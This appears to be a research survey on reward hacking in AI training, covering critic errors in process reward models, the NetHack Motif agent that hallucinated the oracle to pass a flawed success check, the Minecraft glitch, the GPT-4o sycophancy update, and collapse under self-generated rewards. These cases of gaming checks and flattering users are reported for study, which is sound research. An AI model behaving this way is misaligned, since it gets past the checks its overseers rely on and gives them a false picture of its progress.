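Giving a critic more information can reduce its errors. Xiang and colleagues measured how often their critic gave high scores to wrong answers and low scores to correct ones, then averaged the two error rates, so random guessing would score about 50%. On mathematics problems, the average was 17.8% when the critic had the problem's reference solution, 39.2% when it had none, and 50.4% when it had a solution to a different problem. A critic with only 0.6 billion parameters did little better than guessing even with the right solution. References therefore help only if the critic is capable enough to use them, and the model being trained can still exploit the remaining errors.

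Another option is a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compares such critics with ones that only return a number. In one experiment it cites, the critics picked the best of 32 answers to problems unlike those in their training data. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 44.6% with written reasoning and about 39% without it. However, choosing among 32 finished answers is much less likely to expose a critic's errors than training a model for thousands of updates to raise its scores.

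Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the critic learns to predict. In their method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), the critic estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong if all earlier steps were right. The chance that the whole solution is right is the product of the chances that each step is right:

S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(n))

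The reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards for a solution add up to log S. If a solution has three steps with error probabilities of 5%, 10% and 2%, their rewards are −0.051, −0.105 and −0.020. The total is −0.177, or log 0.838, so the estimated chance that the solution is right is 0.838.

This has two advantages over ordinary step scores. No reward is positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. The critic also learns that a solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, whereas an ordinary PRM can score each step without using that answer.

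Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. Adding such a shaping term to a task reward doesn't change which policies are best, but this guarantee has nothing to preserve when the critic is the only reward. The policy then maximizes the critic's estimate for the finished answer. If the critic estimated that an empty reply had almost no chance of being wrong, that reply would receive a total reward close to 0, the highest possible. CRM's protection against such replies therefore depends on what the critic has learned, not on the formula.

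The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several critics and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. PQM in the table is an earlier type of PRM that learns to rank steps.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 13.3% | 36.6% |
| PURE, PRM only | 76.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
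| Correct answer only | 76.2% | 30.0% | 43.7% |
| PURE with correct answers | 82.4% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| CRM with correct answers | 80.4% | 33.3% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the policy's answers became almost entirely repetitive. Training with CRM remained stable even without any reward for correct answers.

The comparison with the ordinary PRM exaggerates the benefit of a better critic because the algorithm added up the step scores, which alone encourages padding when scores are positive. PURE is a fairer comparison because it also removes that incentive, and CRM's average was still 6.3 points higher. But Cheng and colleagues reported 81.8% on MATH-500 for the same base model trained with PURE and PRM scores alone, compared with 76.0% in this comparison, so the size of the gap depends on the training setup.

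CRM's lead over the correct-answer reward is also less certain than it appears from the averages. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 43.3% and 30.0% is four problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, CRM led by only 1.6 points. The more reliable finding is that a policy trained on this critic alone roughly matched one trained on correct answers, without the collapse that the ordinary PRM produced.

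## Two harmless rewards that misbehave together

Reward hacking can also occur when the critic makes no serious error. The best-documented case is Motif, a game-playing agent. The agent played sensibly when trained only on a bonus learned from a language model's preferences, and it learned nothing from the game's reward alone. When researchers added the two rewards together, it learned to pass the game's test for success without doing the task.

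### A bonus made from game messages

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. On 10–20% of screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The team used a language model to judge from these messages how well the agent was playing.

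The researchers recorded screens while an older agent was learning to maximize the game's score, and drew 500,000 pairs of messages from the recordings. For each pair, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 chose one message or neither. They prompted it to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

A smaller network then learned to give each message m a score r(m) that reproduces these choices. For two messages a and b, the scores should satisfy

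P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

A message that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. When Llama 2 had chosen neither message, training pushed the probability toward 50%. The trained network was then frozen and supplied the scores during the agent's training, so Llama 2 never had to evaluate the agent's play.

The team rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and computed the bonus as

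i(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and the threshold ε is the median score. Ignoring the lower half of the scores reduces noise from Llama 2's mistakes, but it also removes any penalty for bad events, such as kicking a kitten. The agent trained on a weighted sum of this bonus and the game's reward, as in RELC.

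### Why the bonus shrinks with repetition

Without the count, the agent could collect the same bonus every time a message reappeared. Dividing by N³ reduces the second bonus to an eighth of the first and the tenth to a thousandth. Even if the message repeated forever, the bonuses would total only about 1.2 times the first, because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.202. Dividing by N or √N instead would let the total grow without limit.

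This protection covers only exact repeats. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" have separate counts, so killing a new kind of monster still earns a full bonus. The counts also reset each episode.

In an appendix experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained the agent to raise its game score and removed the count by setting the exponent to 0. The agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favored interacting with armor and weapons, which is good advice in NetHack, but this version of the task had no commands for doing so, and the agent kept seeking things it could not achieve. Otherwise, performance changed little over a wide range of exponents and thresholds.

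### The oracle task

Surprisingly, an agent trained only on the bonus reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The bonus-only agent killed more monsters and stayed alive longer, while the agent trained only on the score rushed down into dangerous levels.

The bonus also made the agent less likely to kill the pet that accompanies the player. The agent trained on the game's reward killed its pet 99.4% of the time, because doing so earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills. The agent trained only on the bonus killed its pet 33.4% of the time, although this rate varied widely.

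The surprise came in a task where the agent has to find the oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Success earns 50 and everything else earns 0. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, lists the results for each reward:

| Training reward | Success rate | What the agent learned |
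|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0% | Nothing |
| Bonus only | 0% | To explore and survive |
| Both | About 30% | To hallucinate the oracle |

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behavior by AI systems, gives the success rate as 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%.

The team saw that the successful agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster, which it killed and ate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters change at random into other creatures from the game. The agent then stayed next to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the oracle.

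The software that runs the task checks only whether the oracle's symbol appears on the screen next to the agent, so it counted the hallucination as a success. D'Oro calls this wireheading, where an agent manipulates the signal used to measure success instead of achieving what the signal is meant to measure.

### How the agent survived

A reader of D'Oro's post questioned whether this could work 30% of the time. NetHack has about 385 monster types. If a hallucinated monster is equally likely to look like any of them, an agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside it for a 30% chance of seeing it as the oracle. A beginning character would rarely survive that long without fighting back.

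One of Motif's two lead authors looked into the agent's behavior again and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without advancing game time, so the monster gets no chance to attack. The agent stood next to the monster and pressed Enter repeatedly until the oracle appeared.

This makes the trick much less of a gamble than it seemed in the paper, which described the agent as hoping to survive the encounter. Under the reader's assumption, a thousand presses would give a 93% chance of seeing the oracle. Most of the remaining difficulty was probably staying alive until a yellow mold appeared and then killing it.

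### A reworded prompt and a corrected check

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a prompt with nearly the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on uncertainty, and told it to choose the message more likely to show improvement toward the goal. They trained another bonus on Llama 2's new preferences and again combined that bonus with the game's reward. This time, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle.

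The change in wording altered some of Llama 2's preferences, which altered the bonus, and training then produced a different strategy. In the game-score task, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts, so a developer who tested them only there would have missed the effect. But two prompts are too few to show which phrase mattered or how often other wordings would lead to the same trick.

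Agents passed the oracle check much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than with the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. Since most successes with the original prompt were hallucinations, the more capable critic probably made this trick more common.

In another experiment, the team corrected the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often. So the same kind of bonus that had led to hallucinations could also help the agent reach the real goal.

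### Where the fault lay

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that each lead to acceptable behavior produce unacceptable behavior when combined. The description fits the results, but the two rewards played very different roles.

The flaw was in the task reward, whose check accepted a hallucinated oracle, but the bonus made it feasible for an agent to exploit that flaw. Doing so required surviving for a long time, killing a particular monster and eating it, all before receiving any task reward. Messages about killing monsters and finding a corpse to eat were among those with the highest bonuses, so training on the bonus rewarded the agent for several of these steps.

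This differs from a policy that replies "Thank you." because a process reward model overrates that reply. Nothing in the oracle experiment suggests that the bonus favored hallucination over finding the oracle. The bonus was also small compared with the task reward. The team multiplied the game's reward by 10 and the bonus by 0.1, so success was worth 500, while a new message one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1. The agent was pursuing the task reward as the software measured it.

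The failure also differs from one analyzed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. That paper proves, for a small example, that a reward can cause severe misalignment if it gives even slight credit to a useful intermediate goal. Motif's bonus gives such credit, for instance when a door opens. An agent that kept opening doors and never looked for the oracle would fit this analysis, but the hallucinating agent found a false version of the final goal.

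The game's reward was harmless by itself only because the agent was too unskilled to earn it. An agent that learned the same skills another way, such as by imitating human players, might discover the same trick without a bonus. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in Minecraft, where OpenAI first trained an agent to imitate human players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent earned the reward but could not use the item. The flaw was again in how the reward detected success.

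More suitable training can prevent such a trick. An agent trained to imitate only the first few minutes of play did not adopt the trick in Minecraft, possibly because it had a better grasp of basic crafting. Real items also let a player earn later rewards, so relying on the glitch loses reward in the long run. In the oracle task, the agent has no such reason to stop, because a hallucinated oracle earns the full reward and completes the task.

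Two rewards can also interact in a stronger sense, in which the combination makes a bad behavior the best one. Suppose an agent can choose among three behaviors:

| Behavior | Reward A | Reward B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Suppose training on reward A alone leads to behavior X, and training on reward B alone leads to behavior Y. Training on their sum leads to behavior Z, which might be harmful in a way that neither reward measures. The combination would cause that harm however skilled the agent was. The oracle result can be explained without such an interaction, since the task reward already gave hallucinations full reward.

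Giving the task reward more weight would not remove the incentive to hallucinate, because the task reward itself creates that incentive. Potential-based shaping would not help either, since it keeps any flaws in the task reward. The lower success rate on the corrected task suggests that hallucinating was the easier way to earn the reward. The direct remedy is to correct the check, but the team discovered the fault only by watching what the successful agent did.

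### Critics that label messages during training

Motif needs recordings from an agent that has already trained for a billion steps on the game's score, which is a serious limitation in tasks without such a frequent reward. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues removed this limitation with ONI, a system in which the language model labels messages while the agent is learning (*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, 2024; published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2025).

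Three methods turn the labels into a bonus. The simplest stores the language model's label for each message, helpful or unhelpful, and gives a bonus of 1 for helpful messages and 0 for messages without a label. The second trains a classifier on these labels so that the bonus also covers new messages. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. All three divide the bonus by N³.

The language model is much slower than the game, so it labels at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees. Even so, the version with a classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle, where it still performed well. When the team reran Motif with Llama 3.1, there was no significant difference this time between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the oracle and game-score tasks.

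Zheng and colleagues compared ONI with a simpler bonus that measures how closely the words of a message resemble a written goal. This method needs no language model to judge messages, but it matched or nearly matched Motif, including on the oracle task. When the team removed the count, the method's success rate fell to zero on all three tasks they tested. In the *Motif* experiments, agents trained with a bonus that valued every message equally made no meaningful progress toward the oracle. An agent can therefore pass the oracle check without a language model critic, but the bonus must distinguish useful messages from useless ones.

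It is unclear whether ONI's agents passed the check by finding the oracle or by hallucinating it, because Zheng and colleagues report success rates without examining how the agents achieved them. They mention that earlier work had found reward hacking in the oracle task, but they kept the task because it remains difficult. The game settings included a command for eating, so the trick may still have been available. Motif's higher success rate could mean that its agents were better at reaching the oracle, or only that they hallucinated it more often.

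*MaestroMotif* (2024), a successor to Motif, trains separate skills and combines them to carry out tasks that a user describes in words. Part of the combining therefore happens when skills are chosen, rather than in the reward. A faulty success check could still mislead any further training that relied on it.

### Evidence from language models

Klissarov and colleagues suspected that misalignment by composition might also appear in chat models, whose training often combines several rewards. Testing this requires at least three training runs from the same starting model, one with each reward alone and one with both. The misaligned behavior would have to appear only in the combined run. No published experiment on a language model appears to have shown this.

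The closest real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

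As with Motif, separate tests missed a problem with the combination. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the rewards can't be isolated. OpenAI notes that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so a model trained only on these ratings might have become sycophantic too, in which case that reward was not harmless on its own.

Experiments on language model critics have made some of the necessary comparisons. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent trained on both a critic's scores and the outcome failed to finish 44.1% of its attempts within the allowed limit, compared with 0.3% when trained on the outcome alone. The paper attributes this to overuse of behaviors that the critic rewarded, such as inspecting the video. The critic's scores alone might well have caused the same problem. In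 the PURE experiments, combining rewards helped, because adding correct-answer rewards prevented empty replies.

Conflicting rewards can also affect how a model writes. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which the model had to keep track of coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. The model began to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret reliably. This looks like behavior Z in the example above, a compromise that earns something from both rewards. Confirming this would require training on the length penalty alone, which would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all.

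A closer test of Motif's mechanism could use programming tasks whose automatic tests have a flaw that a model can exploit only after several skilled steps. A critic would reward careful investigation of the code, but never exploiting the flaw. If only the model trained on both the critic's reward and the reward for passing the tests learned to exploit the flaw, the experiment would reproduce Motif's result in a language model. A further run with corrected tests would show whether the critic's reward then helped the model solve the tasks properly.

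## Bonuses that change as the agent learns

Motif's message scores stayed fixed while the agent trained. Most exploration bonuses shrink as the agent learns, and some language model critics change because developers retrain them on the policy's latest output. A changing bonus can fail in ways that a fixed one cannot. It may run out before the agent finds the goal, or the agent and its reward may drift away from the task together.

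### Detachment

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a novelty bonus as a resource that the agent consumes. This can lead to a failure the paper calls detachment, in which the agent loses track of the frontier of the area it has explored.

Imagine that an agent starts every episode between two corridors of ten rooms, with the goal at the far end of the west one. Entering a room for the Nth time earns a bonus of 1/√N. The agent first explores west and has just begun to visit the sixth room when a few random actions take it into the east corridor. Every room there is new, so it keeps going east until it has explored the whole corridor, which is a dead end. The bonuses now look like this:

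| Rooms | Visits so far | Bonus for the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| West, 1 to 5 | 99 | 0.1 |
| West, 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| West, 7 to 10 | 0 | 1 |
| East, 1 to 10 | 99 | 0.1 |

The unexplored rooms still offer a full bonus, but the bonuses that first led the agent toward them are nearly gone, so for the first five rooms the agent has no more reason to go west than east.

Detachment requires forgetting as well as a fading bonus, because an agent that remembered the sixth room would still go back for it. Neural networks do forget, so after long training in the east corridor, the agent may no longer be able to get through the west one. Retraining on stored experience could prevent this in theory, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the store would have to be very large. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the same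 difficulty in terms of value estimates, which are hard to keep accurate for distant areas the agent no longer visits.

### Derailment

An agent can also fail to return to the frontier even if it remembers it. Agents discover new places partly by taking random actions, and these actions also disrupt their return. Ecoffet and colleagues call this derailment.

If the route takes 100 exact actions and any random action ruins the attempt, an agent that acts randomly 5% of the time arrives in 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). Lowering the share of random actions to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent then explores very little after it arrives.

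### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore separates the return journey from the exploration. It keeps an archive of the situations it has encountered, grouped into cells. In the simplest version for Atari games, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grayscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats identical images as one cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favoring promising ones such as those with few visits.
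2. Return to that cell by restoring a saved state of the game, without any random actions.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

The archive prevents detachment because it keeps every frontier, and returning without random actions prevents derailment. A second phase trains a policy to imitate the best routes, so that it can also play when the game is unpredictable.

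Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report average scores for the trained policies in games with sticky actions:

| Game | Best earlier method | Go-Explore | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 95,756 | 69,571 |

The team also simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells never found the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the team attributes to derailment.

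These results show that remembering and returning works very well, but they don't measure how much detachment and derailment each held back the earlier methods. Restoring a saved game is also a large advantage over playing from the start, though it isn't essential, since the team found that a policy trained to make the return journey could explore even more efficiently. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of exploring after arrival separately, by switching it on and off within the same algorithm. Agents reached more diverse states with it on.

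### Bonuses that reset every episode

Another remedy is to stop the bonus from fading permanently. An episodic bonus measures novelty only within the current episode, so it starts afresh in the next one. *Never Give Up* (2020) combines such a bonus with a measure of novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives the formula as

i = r_episodic · min(max(α, 1), L)

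The episodic part starts high and shrinks as the agent encounters similar situations in the same episode. The lifelong factor α, capped at L, comes from random network distillation and measures how many standard deviations the prediction error lies above its running average.

Because any α below 1 is treated as 1, the agent still receives the full episodic bonus for a familiar room. In the corridor example, it would therefore receive the bonus for the rooms leading west again in every episode. If α were 3 in the seventh room, the bonus there would be three times that of a familiar room, giving the agent a reason to go beyond the frontier.

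Resetting the bonus is also useful in games that generate a new map for each episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits episodic bonuses with strong results in these games. But the objective never returns to the task reward on its own. If a tour of 20 rooms earns a bonus of 20, and reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent will still prefer the tour after a million episodes. In this respect an episodic bonus is more like a frozen critic than like an ordinary count bonus.

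### What a frozen critic does instead

A policy can't use up a frozen critic's bonus, so detachment does not arise in its original form. Derailment is also easier to avoid, because a developer can return to any partial solution exactly by putting its text back into the model's input. Developers already do this when they label steps by sampling completions.

The more likely problem is that the policy settles on the kinds of solution that the critic scores highly. Suppose a policy uses two correct methods equally often, and the critic gives one 0.9 and the other 0.6. Optimizing a KL-penalized reward fully makes the first method exp(0.3/β) times as likely as the second, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 20, so the first method's share rises from 50% to 95%. A reward based only on correct answers would leave each method at 50%, because both would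 get the same score.

In practice, training on correct answers alone also makes a policy less varied, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. Researchers often use pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a policy always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. If it instead solves each question half the time, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. Another measure is the entropy of the policy's token probabilities, which is near zero when the policy almost always chooses the same next token.

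### Narrowing without a critic

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a policy in training with its starting model, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The policy in training solved new questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer in total. The variety of its answers fell even further on questions it had not solved than on those it had. Because the policy had no correct answer to settle on for the unsolved questions, the paper concludes that the loss of variety spreads to them from the solved ones.

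In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), raising the KL penalty coefficient for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. The paper's remedy is to retrain the policy on stored solutions, balanced across different kinds. It describes Go-Explore's archive as a related idea. Forgetting a rare kind of solution is thus the closest counterpart of detachment in language models, although it can happen without a critic or a fading bonus.

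### Critics that narrow the policy and critics that do not

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a policy with GRPO on the correct-answer reward plus a frozen PRM's scores, averaged over the steps of each answer and given a weight of 0.8. The policy's entropy quickly fell toward zero, much faster than with the correct-answer reward alone, while its answers grew long and repetitive. The added scores also reduced accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per question.

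| Starting model | Before training | Correct answer only | With PRM scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% |

For the 7B model, most of the loss came from two small competition benchmarks, and accuracy on MATH-500 was unchanged. The loss is much clearer for the Llama model, whose accuracy fell on all five benchmarks. When the team used the same PRM only to choose which answers to train on, without adding its scores to the reward, entropy fell gradually. This suggests that the collapse came from optimizing the scores, not just from using a PRM in training.

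In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to analyze data by writing and running code. With an outcome reward alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With a reward that weighted the outcome and the average step score equally, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Pass@3 also increased, so the extra randomness was not just noise.

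Their critic, DataPRM, scores an unrecoverable error 0, a correctable one 0.5 and a sound step 1. An analyst who opens an unfamiliar file, for example, may guess the wrong column name, see an error message and correct the guess. General PRMs often gave such steps very low scores, even in attempts that went on to reach the right answer. DataPRM can also run code to check results. If its score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces that score.

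A separate test shows which answers the general PRMs would push a policy toward. The team sampled several answers per question from a larger model, and each method chose one. The figures are accuracy on DABStep, a data analysis benchmark.

| Method of choosing | From 4 answers | From 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.56% | 24.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.22% | 29.11% |
| Most common answer | 34.66% | 38.00% |
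| DataPRM | 37.11% | 40.89% |

The two mathematics PRMs selected worse answers when given more candidates. A policy trained on either would probably have moved toward the same mistakes. However, Qiu and colleagues compared DataPRM's training run only with outcome-only training, so it is unclear whether the partial credit, the code checks or the correction of the last score kept entropy up.

The two experiments indicate that critic rewards can speed up narrowing or slow it down. Neither team counted how many correct methods its policy still used, which would be the most direct test of the two-method example.

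### The loop between a policy and its reward model

If a frozen critic becomes unreliable as the policy changes, the critic can be trained alongside the policy. The critic then learns from the policy's output while the policy learns from the critic's scores. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied how this can go wrong. An untrained reward model gives noisy rewards, so the policy learns slowly. A poor policy collects uninformative data, so the reward model learns slowly too.

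One of their tasks was to recognize a handwritten digit in a cluttered image through a small window that the policy moves around. A second network, the discriminator, guesses the digit from what the window has shown. The policy's reward is

r = log q − log p

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct digit and p is the probability before looking, or 0.1 if all ten digits are equally common. Early in training, the policy may find the digit and still earn a low reward because the discriminator cannot read it.

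To measure the damage, the team replaced the discriminator with a fixed one from a finished training run. The policy then learned faster and became more accurate, which shows that the noisy rewards had been impairing its learning.

The logarithm makes the noise worse. If an untrained discriminator gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the reward drops by 2.3, compared with only 0.009 when the reward is q − p. Li and colleagues therefore proposed a clipped version of this linear reward, which stabilized training on all their tasks. None of the tasks involved text, although the team lists training on human feedback as an instance of the same loop.

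Developers can slow the loop by retraining the critic only between rounds. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) does this, training each new critic on the latest policy's attempts. But the critic can still fail within a round. When the critic was trained on 10,000 attempts, the reward it gave on held-out tasks kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the policy had moved too far from the critic's training data, or that the critic had too little data.

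### PRIME: a critic that learns from checked answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, retrain the critic at every step of training. Labeling individual steps that often would be too expensive, so their method, PRIME, trains the critic only on whether complete answers are correct. The critic is itself a language model, and its reward for a token is

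r = β · log(π_critic / π_ref)

where π_critic and π_ref are the probabilities that the critic and a frozen reference model give to the token. If β is 0.05 and the critic considers a token twice as likely as the reference model does, the token earns about 0.035. The sum over an answer is the critic's score for the whole answer, and training raises this score for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The individual token rewards come from the same calculation without any labels of their own.

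In the main experiment, the policy, the critic and the reference model all started as copies of one model, so every token reward was initially zero. Each training step then went as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each question, four in the main setup.
2. A rule checks which answers are correct, and a filter discards some questions based on these results.
3. The critic trains on the remaining answers and the results of the check.
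4. The algorithm computes the token rewards and combines them with the correct-answer reward.
5. The policy trains on the combination with PPO's update rule.

In its simplest form, the signal for token t in step 4 is

A = (correct-answer reward) + (sum of token rewards from t to the end)

Training with PRIME took 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward as training with the correct-answer reward alone. Each step took about 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so training was roughly twice as fast overall. In a run of 800 steps, accuracy rose steadily and ended 3.7 points higher than in the run without a critic.

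Retraining the critic mattered for these results. Cui and colleagues tested how well critics could tell the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. A critic trained on 500,000 examples and then frozen started out accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while critics that kept learning got better. Even a critic that began as a copy of the policy's initial model led to better results than the specially trained one.

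This seems to contradict the digit experiment, where a fixed reward model worked better than a learning one, but the fixed models had learned from different data. Li and colleagues took theirs from a finished run, so it had already been trained on the kind of data that a skilled policy produces. A critic trained before reinforcement learning has not, and developers cannot obtain the better kind of fixed model in advance. PRIME also has an advantage over the digit task because a rule labels answers as correct or incorrect for the critic, even when the policy is still weak.

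The accuracy test covered only complete answers, so it doesn't show that the token rewards go to the right tokens. Ye and colleagues object more generally that co-trained critics lack accurate scores for individual steps.

Another of the PRIME experiments points in the same direction. Let v be the critic's score for the text so far. Each token reward is the change in v, so the rewards from token t to the end add up to v(finished answer) − v(text before t). The team compared this with using the critic only as a baseline:

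- As a baseline: A = (correct-answer reward) − v(text before t)
- As a reward: A = (correct-answer reward) + v(finished answer) − v(text before t)

The two versions differ only in v(finished answer), the term that exact potential-based shaping would set to zero. The version that includes it did much better. Some of PRIME's benefit therefore seems to come from a second score for the whole answer, which can change the best policy. This is acceptable as long as the score agrees with the rule, and constant retraining keeps the two close.

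### The policy's own answers as the reward

PRIME's critic depends on the policy's output, but a rule supplies its labels. Some methods use no such rule. Majority voting has the policy answer a question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. Others reward the policy for being confident.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed such methods in a study published at the machine learning conference ICLR. If a share p of the policy's answers agree with the majority, the best policy under a KL-penalized voting reward raises this share to

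p* = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 40% would rise to 64%. If each round reached its optimum and started from the previous result, the next two rounds would bring it to 83% and 93%. The team proves that the share approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update increases its share. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. Training makes the policy give its initial majority answer more often, which helps only if that answer tends to be correct.

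The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions, once with majority voting and once with correct answers. Voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers on three competition benchmarks, but later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The experiments covered five rewards of this type and varied four settings, including the KL penalty. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on the probability of the text tended to make answers very short, while those based on entropy often led to repetitive padding, since repeated tokens are easy to predict.

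He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Answers also become less varied. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) counted the different final answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave to each question. The number fell steadily under majority voting but stayed much higher with training on correct answers, so majority voting causes more narrowing than outcome-only training does.

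### What predicts the collapse

He et al. ran 600 updates on training sets of 32 to 16,384 questions. Training stayed stable with 128 questions or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. After training on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value for 512. They conclude that small sets change the model's answers to particular questions without changing its general behavior. GRPO may also help, because training on a question stops once all the answers to it agree.

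For large sets, the best predictor was the starting model. The team defined collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that checking against the correct answer would give. The table lists seven models in the order they collapsed, with their gains on AIME 2024. The last column shows a common alternative predictor, pass@256 minus pass@1 before training.

| Collapse under majority voting | Gain from training on correct answers | Pass@256 minus pass@1 |
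|---|---|---|
| Step 34 | 0.42 points | 6.67 points |
| Step 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Step 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Step 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Step 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Step 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Step 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training, and the time of collapse predicts the order of these gains better than pass@k does. A developer could therefore choose a starting model using a short run with majority voting, which takes less than a fifth of the computation of a full training run. However, five of the seven models belong to the Qwen family and AIME 2024 is a small test, so the relationship may be less exact for other models and tasks.

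### Self-critique with and without an outside check

A model can also judge its own answers without voting. He and colleagues had models solve Countdown number puzzles and check their own solutions. Around step 200, the accuracy of these judgments fell, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit them. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so the model's judgments could be right even when its solutions were wrong. Judging a long proof or an essay isn't easier than writing one to the same degree.

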